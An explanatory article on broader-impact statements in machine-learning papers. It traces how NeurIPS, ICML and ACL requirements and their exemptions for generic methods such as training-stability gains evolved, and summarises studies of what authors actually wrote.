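# Broader-impact statements in machine-learning papers: what they claim, and how they treat training-stability gains that could speed up scaling

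## What conferences ask authors to say about societal impact

A broader-impact statement is a passage in a research paper that describes the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. Machine-learning conferences began to require these statements in 2020, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, made one a condition of submission. Other venues followed, including the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which asks for a short "impact statement" at the end of the paper. NeurIPS has since moved to a paper checklist, submitted with the paper, on which authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about research practice, including societal impact.

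What a broader-impact statement should cover is fairly obvious for a face-recognition system or a generator of fake video, but much less obvious for a paper on how to train neural networks more reliably. A training method has no application of its own, but it could help anyone, including people with harmful aims, train larger models sooner. Conferences have mostly told authors that they need not discuss this possibility in such papers.

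### How a conference reviews a paper

In machine learning, conferences fill much of the role that journals fill in other sciences. Authors upload an anonymous PDF, which at ICML has up to eight pages of main text plus references and appendices. Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. ICML aims for three reviews per paper. The authors reply to the reviews, and one more exchange follows, but they cannot upload a revised version at this stage. Area chairs, who each oversee a batch of submissions, weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, and the program chairs run the whole process. If the paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final "camera-ready" version. Organisers can also desk-reject a paper, which means turning it away for breaking a formal rule, such as the page limit, before any reviewer has judged its content.

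Reviewers and area chairs can raise an ethics flag on a submission that poses an ethical concern. A separate group of ethics reviewers then comments on the paper. At both NeurIPS and ICML, only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and both conferences reserve this for extreme cases.

### Some terms from model training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To train it, a program repeatedly runs it on examples, measures its error as a number called the loss, and adjusts the values slightly to lower the loss. The optimizer is the rule for making these adjustments, and the learning rate sets their size. A higher learning rate can speed up training, but one that is too high makes training break down. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and scaling means training larger models on more data with more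 compute. In large runs the loss sometimes jumps without warning, which is called a loss spike. The run may recover by itself, or engineers may have to go back to a saved copy and repeat the work, or lose the run. A stability gain is a change in method that makes loss spikes and failed runs rarer, or that lets engineers train with more aggressive settings, such as a higher learning rate.

### The 2018 proposal

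The idea of using peer review to make authors think about harm came from the wider field of computer science. In *It's Time to Do Something*, a proposal first circulated in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists write about the benefits of their inventions and almost never about the damage. They compared this to a medical literature that reports what treatments cure but not their side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant applications consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and that authors support each claimed impact with citations, as they would any other claim.

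What authors must address depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted. The proposal offered a generous starting threshold: if the press had given significant coverage to a harm relevant to the paper, the authors should address it. Hecht and colleagues answered the objection that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology by arguing that researchers already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, so the uncertainty is nothing new. Their worked examples include crowdwork platforms, blockchain systems and assistive devices, all of which have identifiable users. It is harder to say which press coverage would be relevant to an optimizer.

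They did not want reviewers to block publication of a paper because it was likely to do more harm than good, but they thought the community should hold it against researchers who kept choosing such projects. They wanted grant reviewers to be very critical of proposals likely to do net harm. They also expected that some authors would take the duty lightly and that "boilerplate" statements would emerge and be reused within a research area. They discouraged these but thought them better than no statement.

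### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

Two years later NeurIPS took up the proposal. Its call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required authors to cover the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The organisers also reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

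NeurIPS (2020) introduced the first requirement and the first exemption together. In its answers to authors' questions, it confirmed that everyone had to include the section, that the section did not count towards the eight-page limit, and that no paper would be rejected because of this section alone. Authors whose work was "very theoretical", or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen", could write that the discussion was not applicable. For theoretical papers without foreseeable impact, NeurIPS supplied the wording "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". An opt-out is a statement of this kind, in which authors write only that the question does not apply or that they foresee no consequence.

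For training methods, the part about generality matters more than the part about theory, because a paper on loss spikes may consist entirely of experiments and still have no particular application. NeurIPS referred authors to the white paper by Hecht and colleagues, who had asked whether a harm was reasonable to expect. But NeurIPS itself used a narrower test, which was whether the authors had a particular application in view. A method can fail that test because it has so many applications.

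*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared the new NeurIPS requirement with older arrangements. Ethics boards for research on human subjects review risks and benefits before the research starts, but they consider only direct effects on the people studied. Research funders ask early about wider consequences, mostly in language that invites applicants to describe benefits. NeurIPS asked about both good and bad wider consequences, but after authors had finished the work. A statement written then can inform readers and perhaps influence the next project, but it can't shape the research it describes.

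The same authors cited a British funder's experiment as a warning about what happens without guidance. The funder required nanoscience grant applicants to list environmental, health and societal risks. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future societal impacts. In interviews, the applicants described feeling "out of their depth".

Enforcement in the first year was light. Reviewers could flag papers, and the program chairs sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions that year, so an author of an ordinary methods paper had little reason to fear rejection over ethics.

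### From a section to a checklist

The stand-alone section lasted one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), written by that year's program chairs, explains why a checklist replaced it. Authors had said in a survey and at a workshop that they wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs put the questions in the paper template so that authors would see them earlier, while writing. They wanted to burden authors as little as possible, and accepted "no" as an answer to many questions. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about negative impacts rather than punish it.

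With the checklist, authors could discuss societal impact anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impact, but did not require it, so a paragraph on misuse took up space that could have gone to experiments. The checklist's prompts covered only negative impacts, whereas the 2020 call had covered both positive and negative ones.

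NeurIPS has since tightened its rules on the checklist. In 2021, authors could leave it out of the final version of an accepted paper. By May 2024, the template included a warning that papers submitted without the checklist would be desk rejected. The warning is still visible in *Mutual Information Based Re-Trainability Preservation for Pruning and Feature Selection* (2024). In 2026, NeurIPS publishes the checklist answers with the paper.

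The organisers have been less consistent about how much discussion they expect. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* said that submissions "are expected to include a discussion about potential negative societal impacts". But that year's question for authors began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", which lets them decide whether to include any discussion.

The checklist also spread to language research. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), adapted its form largely from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Every author must say whether the paper discusses potential risks, and either cite the section or justify its absence. ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational, and it encourages but does not require their authors to discuss risks "if they see a path to any positive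 or negative applications". But it did not carry over any exemption for optimizers, and its example risks still include the environmental impact of training huge models. Submissions that systematically omit sections or justifications face desk rejection. Since EMNLP 2025, an ACL conference, the answers have been published with accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* announced.

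### ICML's standard sentence

ICML went back to the stand-alone section. Authors must include a statement on the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work, placed before the references and outside the page limit. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, a February 2024 post signed by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes the ICML rule as recent, and the rule has changed little since.

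ICML also provides a standard two-sentence statement for authors who have nothing to highlight. In it, authors state that the paper "presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning" and acknowledge "many potential societal consequences", "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This 2026 wording differs from the 2025 template by little more than a grammatical correction, from "none which" to "none of which".

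Authors who used the ready-made NeurIPS opt-out of 2020 denied that their work had any foreseeable consequence, whereas those who use ICML's grant that there are many and decline to single any out. Almost no finding could prove the ICML statement wrong, which makes it easier to defend but less informative. Jessica, who had worked on two studies of NeurIPS statements, mocked it as a claim to be terribly important that stops for lack of space. She proposed that authors treat societal impact as part of their survey of related work and cite existing criticism, since few of them have the training or the incentive to write good criticism of their own.

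ICML lets authors copy the standard impact sentence word for word only if the implications of their work are those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". It encourages them to consider whether any implications warrant discussion, and warns that the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review", which gives authors who expect a flag a reason to be careful.

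ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines list six categories for such flags: discrimination, inappropriate applications, irresponsible research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, and research integrity. The example under inappropriate applications is a paper with a direct connection to human rights, such as one on weapons. None of the categories is about making AI systems in general cheaper or faster to build.

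### The general-method exemption, 2022 and 2026

NeurIPS has gone further than other venues in saying what papers on generic methods may leave out. Its 2022 guidance expected many papers to be foundational and not tied to an application, but cautioned that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts". Authors who saw a direct path to a negative application should point it out, even if the problem was not specific to their work. For example, a theoretical paper on fairness might warn readers against relying too much on mathematical measures of fairness. A paper that improved the quality of generative models might mention that deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) can be used for disinformation. However, a paper on "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" did not need to mention that the algorithm could help people train deepfake generators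 faster.

This last illustration, the general-method exemption, is curious because NeurIPS names the harm and the mechanism that leads to it while excusing authors from mentioning either. The two deepfake cases differ in how directly the work leads to harm. Better generative models produce better fakes, while a better optimizer produces better models of every kind, a few of which make fakes.

The NeurIPS template for 2026 keeps part of this passage. The following elements survive, with small changes of wording:

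- the expectation that many papers will be foundational and have no tie to an application;
- the duty to point out a direct path to negative applications;
- the example of better generative models and deepfakes;
- the exemption for generic optimizers.

The template has also dropped the clause that foundational research can have societal impacts, the words "even if it's not specific to your work", and the example of a theoretical paper on fairness. The list of example harms no longer includes the environmental impact of training huge models. Authors who identify negative impacts "could" now discuss ways to reduce them, whereas the 2022 wording was "should". The exemption remains without the caution that preceded it, so the text is more permissive toward foundational work than it was four years earlier.

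The template has become more demanding in two other respects. The question again covers positive as well as negative impacts, and authors must now justify every answer, including "not applicable", in one or two sentences, which was optional in 2022. For the question on broader impacts, NeurIPS defines "not applicable" to mean "that there is no societal impact of the work performed". Claiming this goes much further than relying on the optimizer exemption, which only permits an author to leave out one remote harm.

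NeurIPS's own texts differ in some details. A printout of its guideline page from April 2026, posted by a third party, still opens with the condition "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" and makes the justification optional. Both texts have the same exemption for generic optimizers.

Besides the checklist, NeurIPS has a Code of Ethics. The 2026 handbook repeats that no paper needs a section titled "broader impacts", but it also reproduces the Code, under which authors should communicate "the known or anticipated consequences of research". Under the Code, which makes no exception for generic methods, authors should also consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, and whether the work will add substantially to greenhouse gas emissions.

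Authors may say more than conferences require. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) tests a change to the training objective of language models that keeps their word choices more varied. The technique has no particular application, but Mahapatra still answered yes to the broader-impacts question in the current checklist, which the paper reproduces, and named the risk that models trained this way could evade detectors of AI-written text.

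### Where stability gains fall

ICML has an exemption similar to the NeurIPS one. In its 2026 ethics guidelines, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated with the proposed methods", but does not require them to cover some other risks comprehensively, in particular those from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

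| Venue and year | What authors must provide | What authors may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | A broader-impact section, outside the page limit | The whole discussion, if the work is very theoretical or too general for a foreseen application |
| NeurIPS 2022 | A checklist answer on negative impacts; justification optional | For generic optimizers, the faster training of harmful models |
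| ACL Rolling Review, current form | A checklist answer on risks, with a section reference or a justification | Nothing specific to generic methods; authors of foundational work are only encouraged to discuss risks |
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist answer on positive and negative impacts, with a justification | Same as in 2022 |
| ICML 2026 | An impact statement, outside the page limit | Detail, if the standard sentence fits; full treatment of speculative risks from general-purpose methods |

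A stability gain normally falls under these exemptions. A new optimizer, a different way to set a network's initial values or a rule that limits the size of updates is a generic method in NeurIPS's sense. The possible harm is that somebody trains a dangerous model sooner or more cheaply, and NeurIPS says papers on generic methods can omit that harm. At ICML, such papers can use the standard sentence.

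These exemptions do not fit stability papers perfectly. ICML's ethics guidelines excuse authors from discussing unforeseeable or speculative uses, but larger training runs are neither if the authors present them as the purpose of the method. Read literally, that clause would not cover such a paper, although the standard sentence still could if larger models count as a well-established result of progress in the field. A paper can also stop being generic because of what is released with it. If the authors demonstrate a stability gain on a large language model and then release the model, NeurIPS has a separate checklist question about safeguards against misuse, and the exemption for optimizers does not apply to it.

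## What published statements say: counts and close readings

Because the rules are so loose, authors largely decide how much to write about the consequences of their work. Several groups of researchers have counted or closely read the resulting statements. Most of these studies cover NeurIPS papers from 2020 and 2021, so they are a historical record of how authors first reacted to a new rule. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover music and language research. None of the groups counted how many authors mention faster scaling, though a few of their categories are closely related.

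### Before the requirement

Birhane and colleagues provide a baseline in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, when neither conference required a statement. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property presented as desirable. They found no reference to possible negative effects in 98 of the papers, including papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images. One of the other two mentioned negative effects without discussing them, and the other discussed them.

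Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, so their percentages don't describe the average paper. Pairs of annotators read 40 of the papers independently. They agreed well on whether a paper mentioned harm, but only moderately on which values it expressed. The finding about harm is therefore more reliable, and it means that even a poor statement in 2020 was usually more than authors had written about harm before.

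### Who opted out in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings and labelled 185 of them (10%) as opt-outs.

To get this figure, Ashurst and colleagues labelled by hand only the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer, and assumed that anyone who wrote more had engaged with the question. Of the 361, 74 were ambiguous. Some authors implied that the question did not apply and then mentioned real-world applications. Others anticipated no impacts beyond those "well understood by now", or wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs. Counting none of them would give 140 opt-outs (7%) and counting all of them 214 (11%), so the total doesn't depend much on these decisions. The 60-word threshold is a bigger weakness,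 because an author who takes 80 words to explain that a theorem has no consequences counts as having engaged with the question.

Opt-out rates varied little by region or between universities and companies, but they varied a lot by subject. Authors opted out in 25% of Theory papers and 24% of Optimization papers, compared with 2% in Applications and 1% in Social Aspects of Machine Learning. Theory and Optimization made up 17% of the papers and about 43% of the opt-outs. By subtraction, the six subject areas outside these four had an average opt-out rate of about 8%. Those six include Deep Learning and Algorithms, which also contain many general-purpose methods.

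Fewer authors opted out than the rules allowed. Three quarters of authors in Theory and Optimization wrote a statement, although many of them were exempt because their work was theoretical or general.

The statements were short, with a median of 138 words and a mean of 169 across the whole collection. Those in Theory and Optimization averaged 117 and 118 words, compared with 203 in Applications. The shortest were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, is in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discusses misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. One paper proves little, but it fits the logic of the exemptions for people who train a very large model to write much more about its misuse than people who improve optimizers, who typically write a paragraph.

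Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure tone. They used WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, to list synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation", and counted how often each group occurred. On average, synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The averages were 1.3 for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation".

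They call these counts a crude proxy, and that is fair. If a statement says a method could help hospitals, the count misses this benefit unless one of the listed words appears. Words such as "positive" and "negative" also have technical uses in machine learning, as in "false positive". The size of the gap depends partly on how many common words each list contains. The best reason to believe the counts is that they agree with what people found when they read the statements closely.

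### What authors wrote about

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 randomly chosen statements from the same conference. The first author sorted passages into themes, and all three met regularly to check the sorting. They stopped at 300 because further statements added little new. They then went back through the whole sample and counted the main themes, allowing a statement to fall under several.

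| Theme | Share of 300 statements | What authors typically wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | The method saves time, money or computation |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Biased data could lead to unfair decisions, or the method reduces bias |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | The system fails less often or resists attacks |
| Privacy | 19.3% | The method protects personal data, or makes surveillance easier |
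| Generalizability | 15.3% | The method works in more settings |
| Environment | 10% | Less computation saves energy, or training consumes it |
| Employment | 6.3% | Automation could displace workers or make them more productive |
| Democratization | 5.7% | More people can use the technology |

With a sample of this size, the 30% for efficiency could be off by about five percentage points and the smaller shares by about three. Nanayakkara and colleagues report no measure of agreement between independent coders, so the distinction between categories such as efficiency and environment depends on one person's reading, checked in discussion.

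Some authors listed only benefits, and a few stated outright that there was no downside ("no one is put at disadvantage from this research"). Authors often described benefits for several sentences and then added a brief caveat. One group ended by observing that any reinforcement-learning method (one that trains a system by rewarding good behaviour) could have military uses, and that theirs was "no exception". A caveat like that applies to every paper in the area, so readers learn nothing from it about this particular paper.

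Another group argued that their method improved existing capabilities without adding a radically new one, and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology already available to all. This is a claim about the paper's marginal effect, the difference that publishing it makes. It is a more serious argument than a plain denial because evidence could count for or against it, but the group offered no evidence.

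### Efficiency as a benefit in itself

Authors often presented efficiency as good without giving a reason. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one statement whose authors hoped to make a method "more tractable, efficient, and broadly applicable" but did not connect this to any effect on society.

Authors who did give reasons mostly cited savings or access. Some wrote that their work cuts the energy needed for a task, or the carbon footprint of building AI models. One group, presenting a faster statistical procedure, wrote that researchers could now analyse data sets that used to require a computing cluster. Another described a way for volunteers to pool their computers and train models "on the scale currently available only to large corporations". Nanayakkara and colleagues classified such claims as democratization, and found that authors nearly always meant them positively.

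Some researchers working on fairly general techniques did explain, in a sentence or two, how wider access could lead to harm. One group working on image generation wrote that easier access "can lower the technical entry barrier to misusers of this technology", for example to make deepfakes. Another group, working on cheaper hardware for neural networks, warned that wider availability could worsen surveillance and breaches of privacy. Both groups reasoned that making a technology easier to obtain also makes it easier to misuse, an argument that NeurIPS later exempted optimizer papers from making.

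It is unknown how many statements warned that a method could speed up the training of harmful models, but such warnings were probably rare in 2020. Only 17 of the 300 statements fell under democratization. Another 31 mentioned timing, a theme that includes claims that the work might bring some outcome forward, but most gave no more detail than "immediate" or "long-term".

Birhane and colleagues found a different idea of efficiency in the main text of papers. Efficiency was among the values in 84% of their 100 papers, but only 15% of those papers also valued needing few resources. More commonly, authors praised efficiency because it let them use larger models or more data with the same resources. For example, one group advertised a system that "scales to thousands of machines". Birhane and colleagues found evidence in many papers that efficiency helps with scaling up, but found none in any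 paper that it helps people with few resources or reduces the use of energy or hardware. They compare this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently.

The comparison is loose, because the two studies cover different years and Birhane and colleagues looked only at highly cited work. They also argue that the field's values concentrate power, and a reader with other views might have described the same sentences differently. Still, main texts tended to present efficiency as a way to build bigger models, while impact statements tended to present it as a way to save energy or let more people take part. A method can do all of these, but the energy saving shrinks or disappears if its users use the savings for larger runs.

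### Claims that theory has no consequences

In 27 of the 300 statements (9%), Nanayakkara and colleagues found authors who argued that because their work was theoretical, it had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. Some ruled out any foreseeable consequence and concluded that the discussion did not apply, while others ruled out only direct negative consequences and went on to describe benefits.

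In another 30 statements (10%), authors called their work theoretical and then named possible or indirect consequences. One team suggested that their results could guide the design of security tools that stop people's online activity from leaking private information. Authors who called their work theoretical split almost evenly on what followed from that. The split suggests that being theoretical does not by itself determine what consequences work has. But the two groups may have been doing quite different kinds of theory, and Nanayakkara and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not compare the papers themselves.

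The 9% is close to the 10% opt-out rate that Ashurst and colleagues found, but the figures measure different things. An author could opt out by copying the ready-made NeurIPS sentence without giving theory as the reason. An author who saw no harm because the work was theoretical could still write a long paragraph about benefits, which would not be an opt-out.

After NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, some authors still claimed that theoretical work has no societal impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for five phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact". They found a statement in 768 papers (32.9%) and read a random sample of 231. Eighteen of those (7.8%) included the claim. One group wrote, "As a theoretical work,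 we do not anticipate any potential negative societal impacts".

The step from 9% to 7.8% does not show a decline, because writing about impact was mandatory in 2020 and optional in 2021. In 2021, authors who thought their theorem harmless could leave the subject out, and the search found no statement in two thirds of papers. The 7.8% covers only those who chose to write about impact and said there was none. Liu and colleagues checked for missed statements by reading a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match, and found none. That sample is too small to show that the search missed few statements. Even if one in ten of the unmatched papers contained a statement, a sample of twelve would include none of them about 28% of the time.

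### Who should deal with the harm

Liu and colleagues focused mainly on responsibility. They asked whether authors seemed to think they could do anything about the harms they named, and whom they expected to act.

Many authors attributed harm to causes outside their own work. In 14% of the statements, they wrote about malicious users who might make deepfakes or spy on people, and in 18% they warned about use outside the intended setting. Others blamed biased input. Liu and colleagues give the share for biased input as 14%, but their count of 23 statements comes to 10%. When authors said who should prevent the harm, they tended to name practitioners and urge them to take "care" or "caution" without saying how. Some left prevention to future research.

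Some authors also attributed risks to their research area as a whole. A paper on clustering, the automatic grouping of similar data, said that clustering in general raises issues of fairness and privacy and that its own research should add no new negative impact "beyond what is already known". According to Liu and colleagues, such statements defend the paper and also excuse its authors from doing anything about the shared problem. This argument is especially likely to appeal to researchers who develop general methods, and it is often correct about a single paper. But if every author in an area relies on it, nobody discusses the papers' combined effect.

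Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in only 26 of the 231 statements (11%). In five statements (2.2%), they had put one into practice. One of those five groups had named the environmental harm from training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and offered its own more efficient algorithm as a remedy. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative impacts that year, authors discussed positive ones in 36% of the statements. In two statements, they asserted that the benefits would outweigh the harms, and Liu and colleagues complain that such authors don't actually weigh them against each other.

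The same study covers 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers that reviewers had flagged. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers are not public, so accepted papers are heavily overrepresented. In about half of the reviews, ethics reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss an issue, and in about a quarter they asked them to mitigate one. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat problems common to a whole research area. One wrote that possible misuse was not unique to the image-generation method under review and should not block acceptance. Another told authors that by advancing the state of the art their work "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem". A third described a submission as a very "upstream" methodological contribution but still wanted some discussion of possible applications. The last comment shows that a reviewer could ask for more than the guidance required, at least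 once a paper had been flagged.

### Optional and compulsory statements in music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence from a field where the harms are easy to name. It covers the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval, which gives authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of the 133 papers, 37 (28%) included this page. Six of these statements only reported an ethics board's approval, and two more only stated that there was no issue or described the data. Among the remaining 29, the most common concerns were copyright infringement (13 statements) and the displacement of musicians and sound engineers (eight). Three mentioned climate impact.

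Requiring a statement did not produce better discussion at a second conference, on new musical interfaces. Barnett and colleagues found the required section in 49 of 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025. But the conference asks authors about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most covered only those topics, in a single paragraph.

The third group in the study, 25 prominent papers on music generation, is closer to work on large models. Twenty of the papers have at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 include some kind of ethics statement, and none mentions the environment. Barnett and colleagues picked nine of the papers themselves and judged on their own which statements were "effective", so the exact figures deserve little weight. But training a music generator uses a lot of computation, so the omission of the environment is telling.

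### Risk answers at EMNLP 2025

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied the checklists that ACL Rolling Review began to publish with accepted papers in 2025. Their study is much larger than the one on music. They extracted the answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, with 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a second track for accepted papers with narrower contributions or less exhaustive evaluation. They used a language model for part of the extraction. They checked 2,911 items by hand and found three errors, so the extracted answers are probably reliable.

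Their interpretation of those answers is less well supported. The checklist asks, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of main-track authors dismissed potential risks. This figure appears to combine "no" with "not applicable", since they mention 223 "no" answers in the main track, which is about 12% of its papers. If so, roughly 41% answered "not applicable".

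Neither answer amounts to a claim that the work is safe. "No" means that the paper does not discuss risks. ACL Rolling Review accepts this answer if authors justify it, and does not count it as grounds for rejection. Jinnath and Zhao nevertheless describe authors who answered "no" as claiming that their work carries no risks. "Not applicable" comes closer to such a claim, because the legend printed on the checklists defines it as meaning that the question does not apply to the work. It is still weaker than the same answer at NeurIPS, where authors who give it deny any societal impact. The study supports the narrower conclusion that about half of the authors did not report discussing risks.

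The design of the form may explain part of this. Authors must justify a "yes" or a "no", but "not applicable" requires nothing further, so it takes the least effort. Even when a justification was required, 17% of the "no" answers on risks left it empty. NeurIPS requires authors to justify every answer, but that does not ensure that the justification addresses the question. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), for example, justifies its broader-impacts answer with "a deep benchmark analysis uncovering trends in model selection strategies and dataset regimes", which describes the study and names no impact.

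A "yes" answer does not always mean that a paper discusses risks. Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues (2026), in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* attached to their paper on promotional language in biomedical research, answered "yes" to the risk question and pointed to their Limitations section. That can be a good answer, but Jinnath and Zhao found papers in which the section cited for risks covers only technical shortcomings. They did not systematically check how many "yes" answers point to a real discussion of risks, so the share of papers with one could be well below 47%.

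The study's abstract reports contradictory answers in 6% of checklists, but the body gives 281 main-track papers, or 15.5%. Jinnath and Zhao judged the quality of justifications only by word count, and they admit that a ten-word reason can be adequate.

NLP researchers comply when a requirement is firm. *What Limits Us?* (2026) examines 16,067 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2022 to 2025, when authors had to include a section on limitations. Only 95 papers, or 0.6%, lacked one, and in 50 of these the authors discussed limitations elsewhere. Authors responded very differently to the risk question, which they could answer with "not applicable". These counts don't measure the quality of the sections, and a limitation such as a small data set is much easier to identify than a consequence for society.

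### The missing count for ICML

Nobody appears to have published a count of ICML impact statements for 2024 to 2026. This is the most important gap for work on training methods, because ICML still requires a separate statement. It is unknown how many papers use ICML's standard sentence, or whether optimization papers use it more often than applied ones.

A text search would find most copies of the sentence, so a rough count would be easy, but deciding what the copies mean would be harder. The sentence is short enough that the method of Ashurst and colleagues would require labelling it by hand. It also resembles the statements they found ambiguous, because the author concedes that there are many consequences and discusses none. ICML's opt-out rate could be far above the 10% of NeurIPS 2020 if the sentence is classed as an opt-out, or close to zero if it is classed as engagement.

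## What authors report and what they change: surveys, interviews and tracking

Authors seem to have written their 2020 NeurIPS statements quickly, without help, and believing that reviewers would ignore them. The evidence is a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) of the company Element AI, in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They advertised an anonymous online form on mailing lists, chat groups and social media. Of the 50 people who replied, 72% were academics and 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

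Of those 37, 31 wrote the statement only with their co-authors. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and almost half found it easy. More than three quarters believed the statements played no part in the decision on their paper. Nearly 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge a statement, yet 43% were confident theirs was good enough. Their confidence had some basis, since NeurIPS had promised not to reject papers over the statement alone, and most of those who spent less than an hour on it had their papers accepted.

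Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement by 56% to 44%. Those who worked on theory split evenly, although some complained that their work was too far from applications for anything but speculation. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another predicted that statements would become a formality once authors could look at earlier papers for inspiration. ICML has since provided a standard sentence, so authors no longer need to consult earlier papers.

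These percentages are rough. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of 10 to 16 points, and this sample was not random, because people with strong feelings about the requirement were more likely to respond.

When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents chose examples of statements. Examples would help authors who don't know where to start, but authors could also copy them. Prunkl and colleagues saw the same problem with guidance in general, since too little leads to poor statements and too much detail could lead to boilerplate.

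### Why researchers put the question off

The survey shows how authors handled the requirement, but not whether they had thought about consequences before they had to. For *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities for 30 to 45 minutes each. Half were professors and the rest were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine of the 20 worked mainly in AI. The team chose people whose applied research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public.

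All 20 researchers called it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so except when required to, in grant applications, ethics-board applications and conference statements. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none. None of the 20 had used any existing tools for the purpose, such as card decks with prompts about a technology's effects.

The interviewees had several reasons for leaving the matter to others. Some relied on their university's ethics board, although US rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. Some thought well-intentioned research was unlikely to do harm. Many considered their work too early-stage to matter. One language researcher argued that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale would probably have used a different model, which is a claim about marginal effect. Yet 18 of the 20 remembered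 at least one case of their own research having unintended consequences.

They also described pressure to publish fast. Junior researchers felt it most and often assumed their advisers had already thought about possible harm. Several professors assumed students had learned to deal with such problems in ethics courses.

Researchers sometimes change course because of possible harm. Thirteen interviewees said that an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions, and three of them had ended a project or dropped an idea. One student's adviser turned down a proposal because it had harmful uses. In these accounts, the cause was an incident, a public reaction or a colleague's warning. Nobody described a project that changed because its authors had to write an impact statement.

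Do and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have overstated their concern, because people like to appear conscientious in interviews about ethics. This makes their admission that none of them looked ahead more believable. The sample includes no pure theorists, and Do and colleagues suspect that researchers further from applications may answer differently. If people who build public systems think their work is too preliminary to cause harm, people who design optimizers probably think the same of theirs, but nobody has interviewed them about it.

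Companies do much of the work on training large models, and their researchers have further reasons for caution or neglect. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact*, interviewed 25 industry researchers and identified four influences on whether they engage with the subject:

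- their relationship with the teams that build products;
- a company culture that puts innovation and speed first;
- disagreements and misconceptions about what societal impact is;
- a lack of support for assessing it.

Prunkl and colleagues expected employers to be a source of bias, because a company can face lawsuits or lose business over a risk that its own staff describe in print. Barnett and colleagues found a possible example in their review of music papers. Copyright infringement was the most common concern in the conference statements, but it came up in only two of the 13 statements in prominent papers on music generation, most of which came mainly from companies. Barnett and colleagues suggest that industry authors were wary of acknowledging the problem, but the two sets of papers also differ in subject, so the difference is weak evidence about motives.

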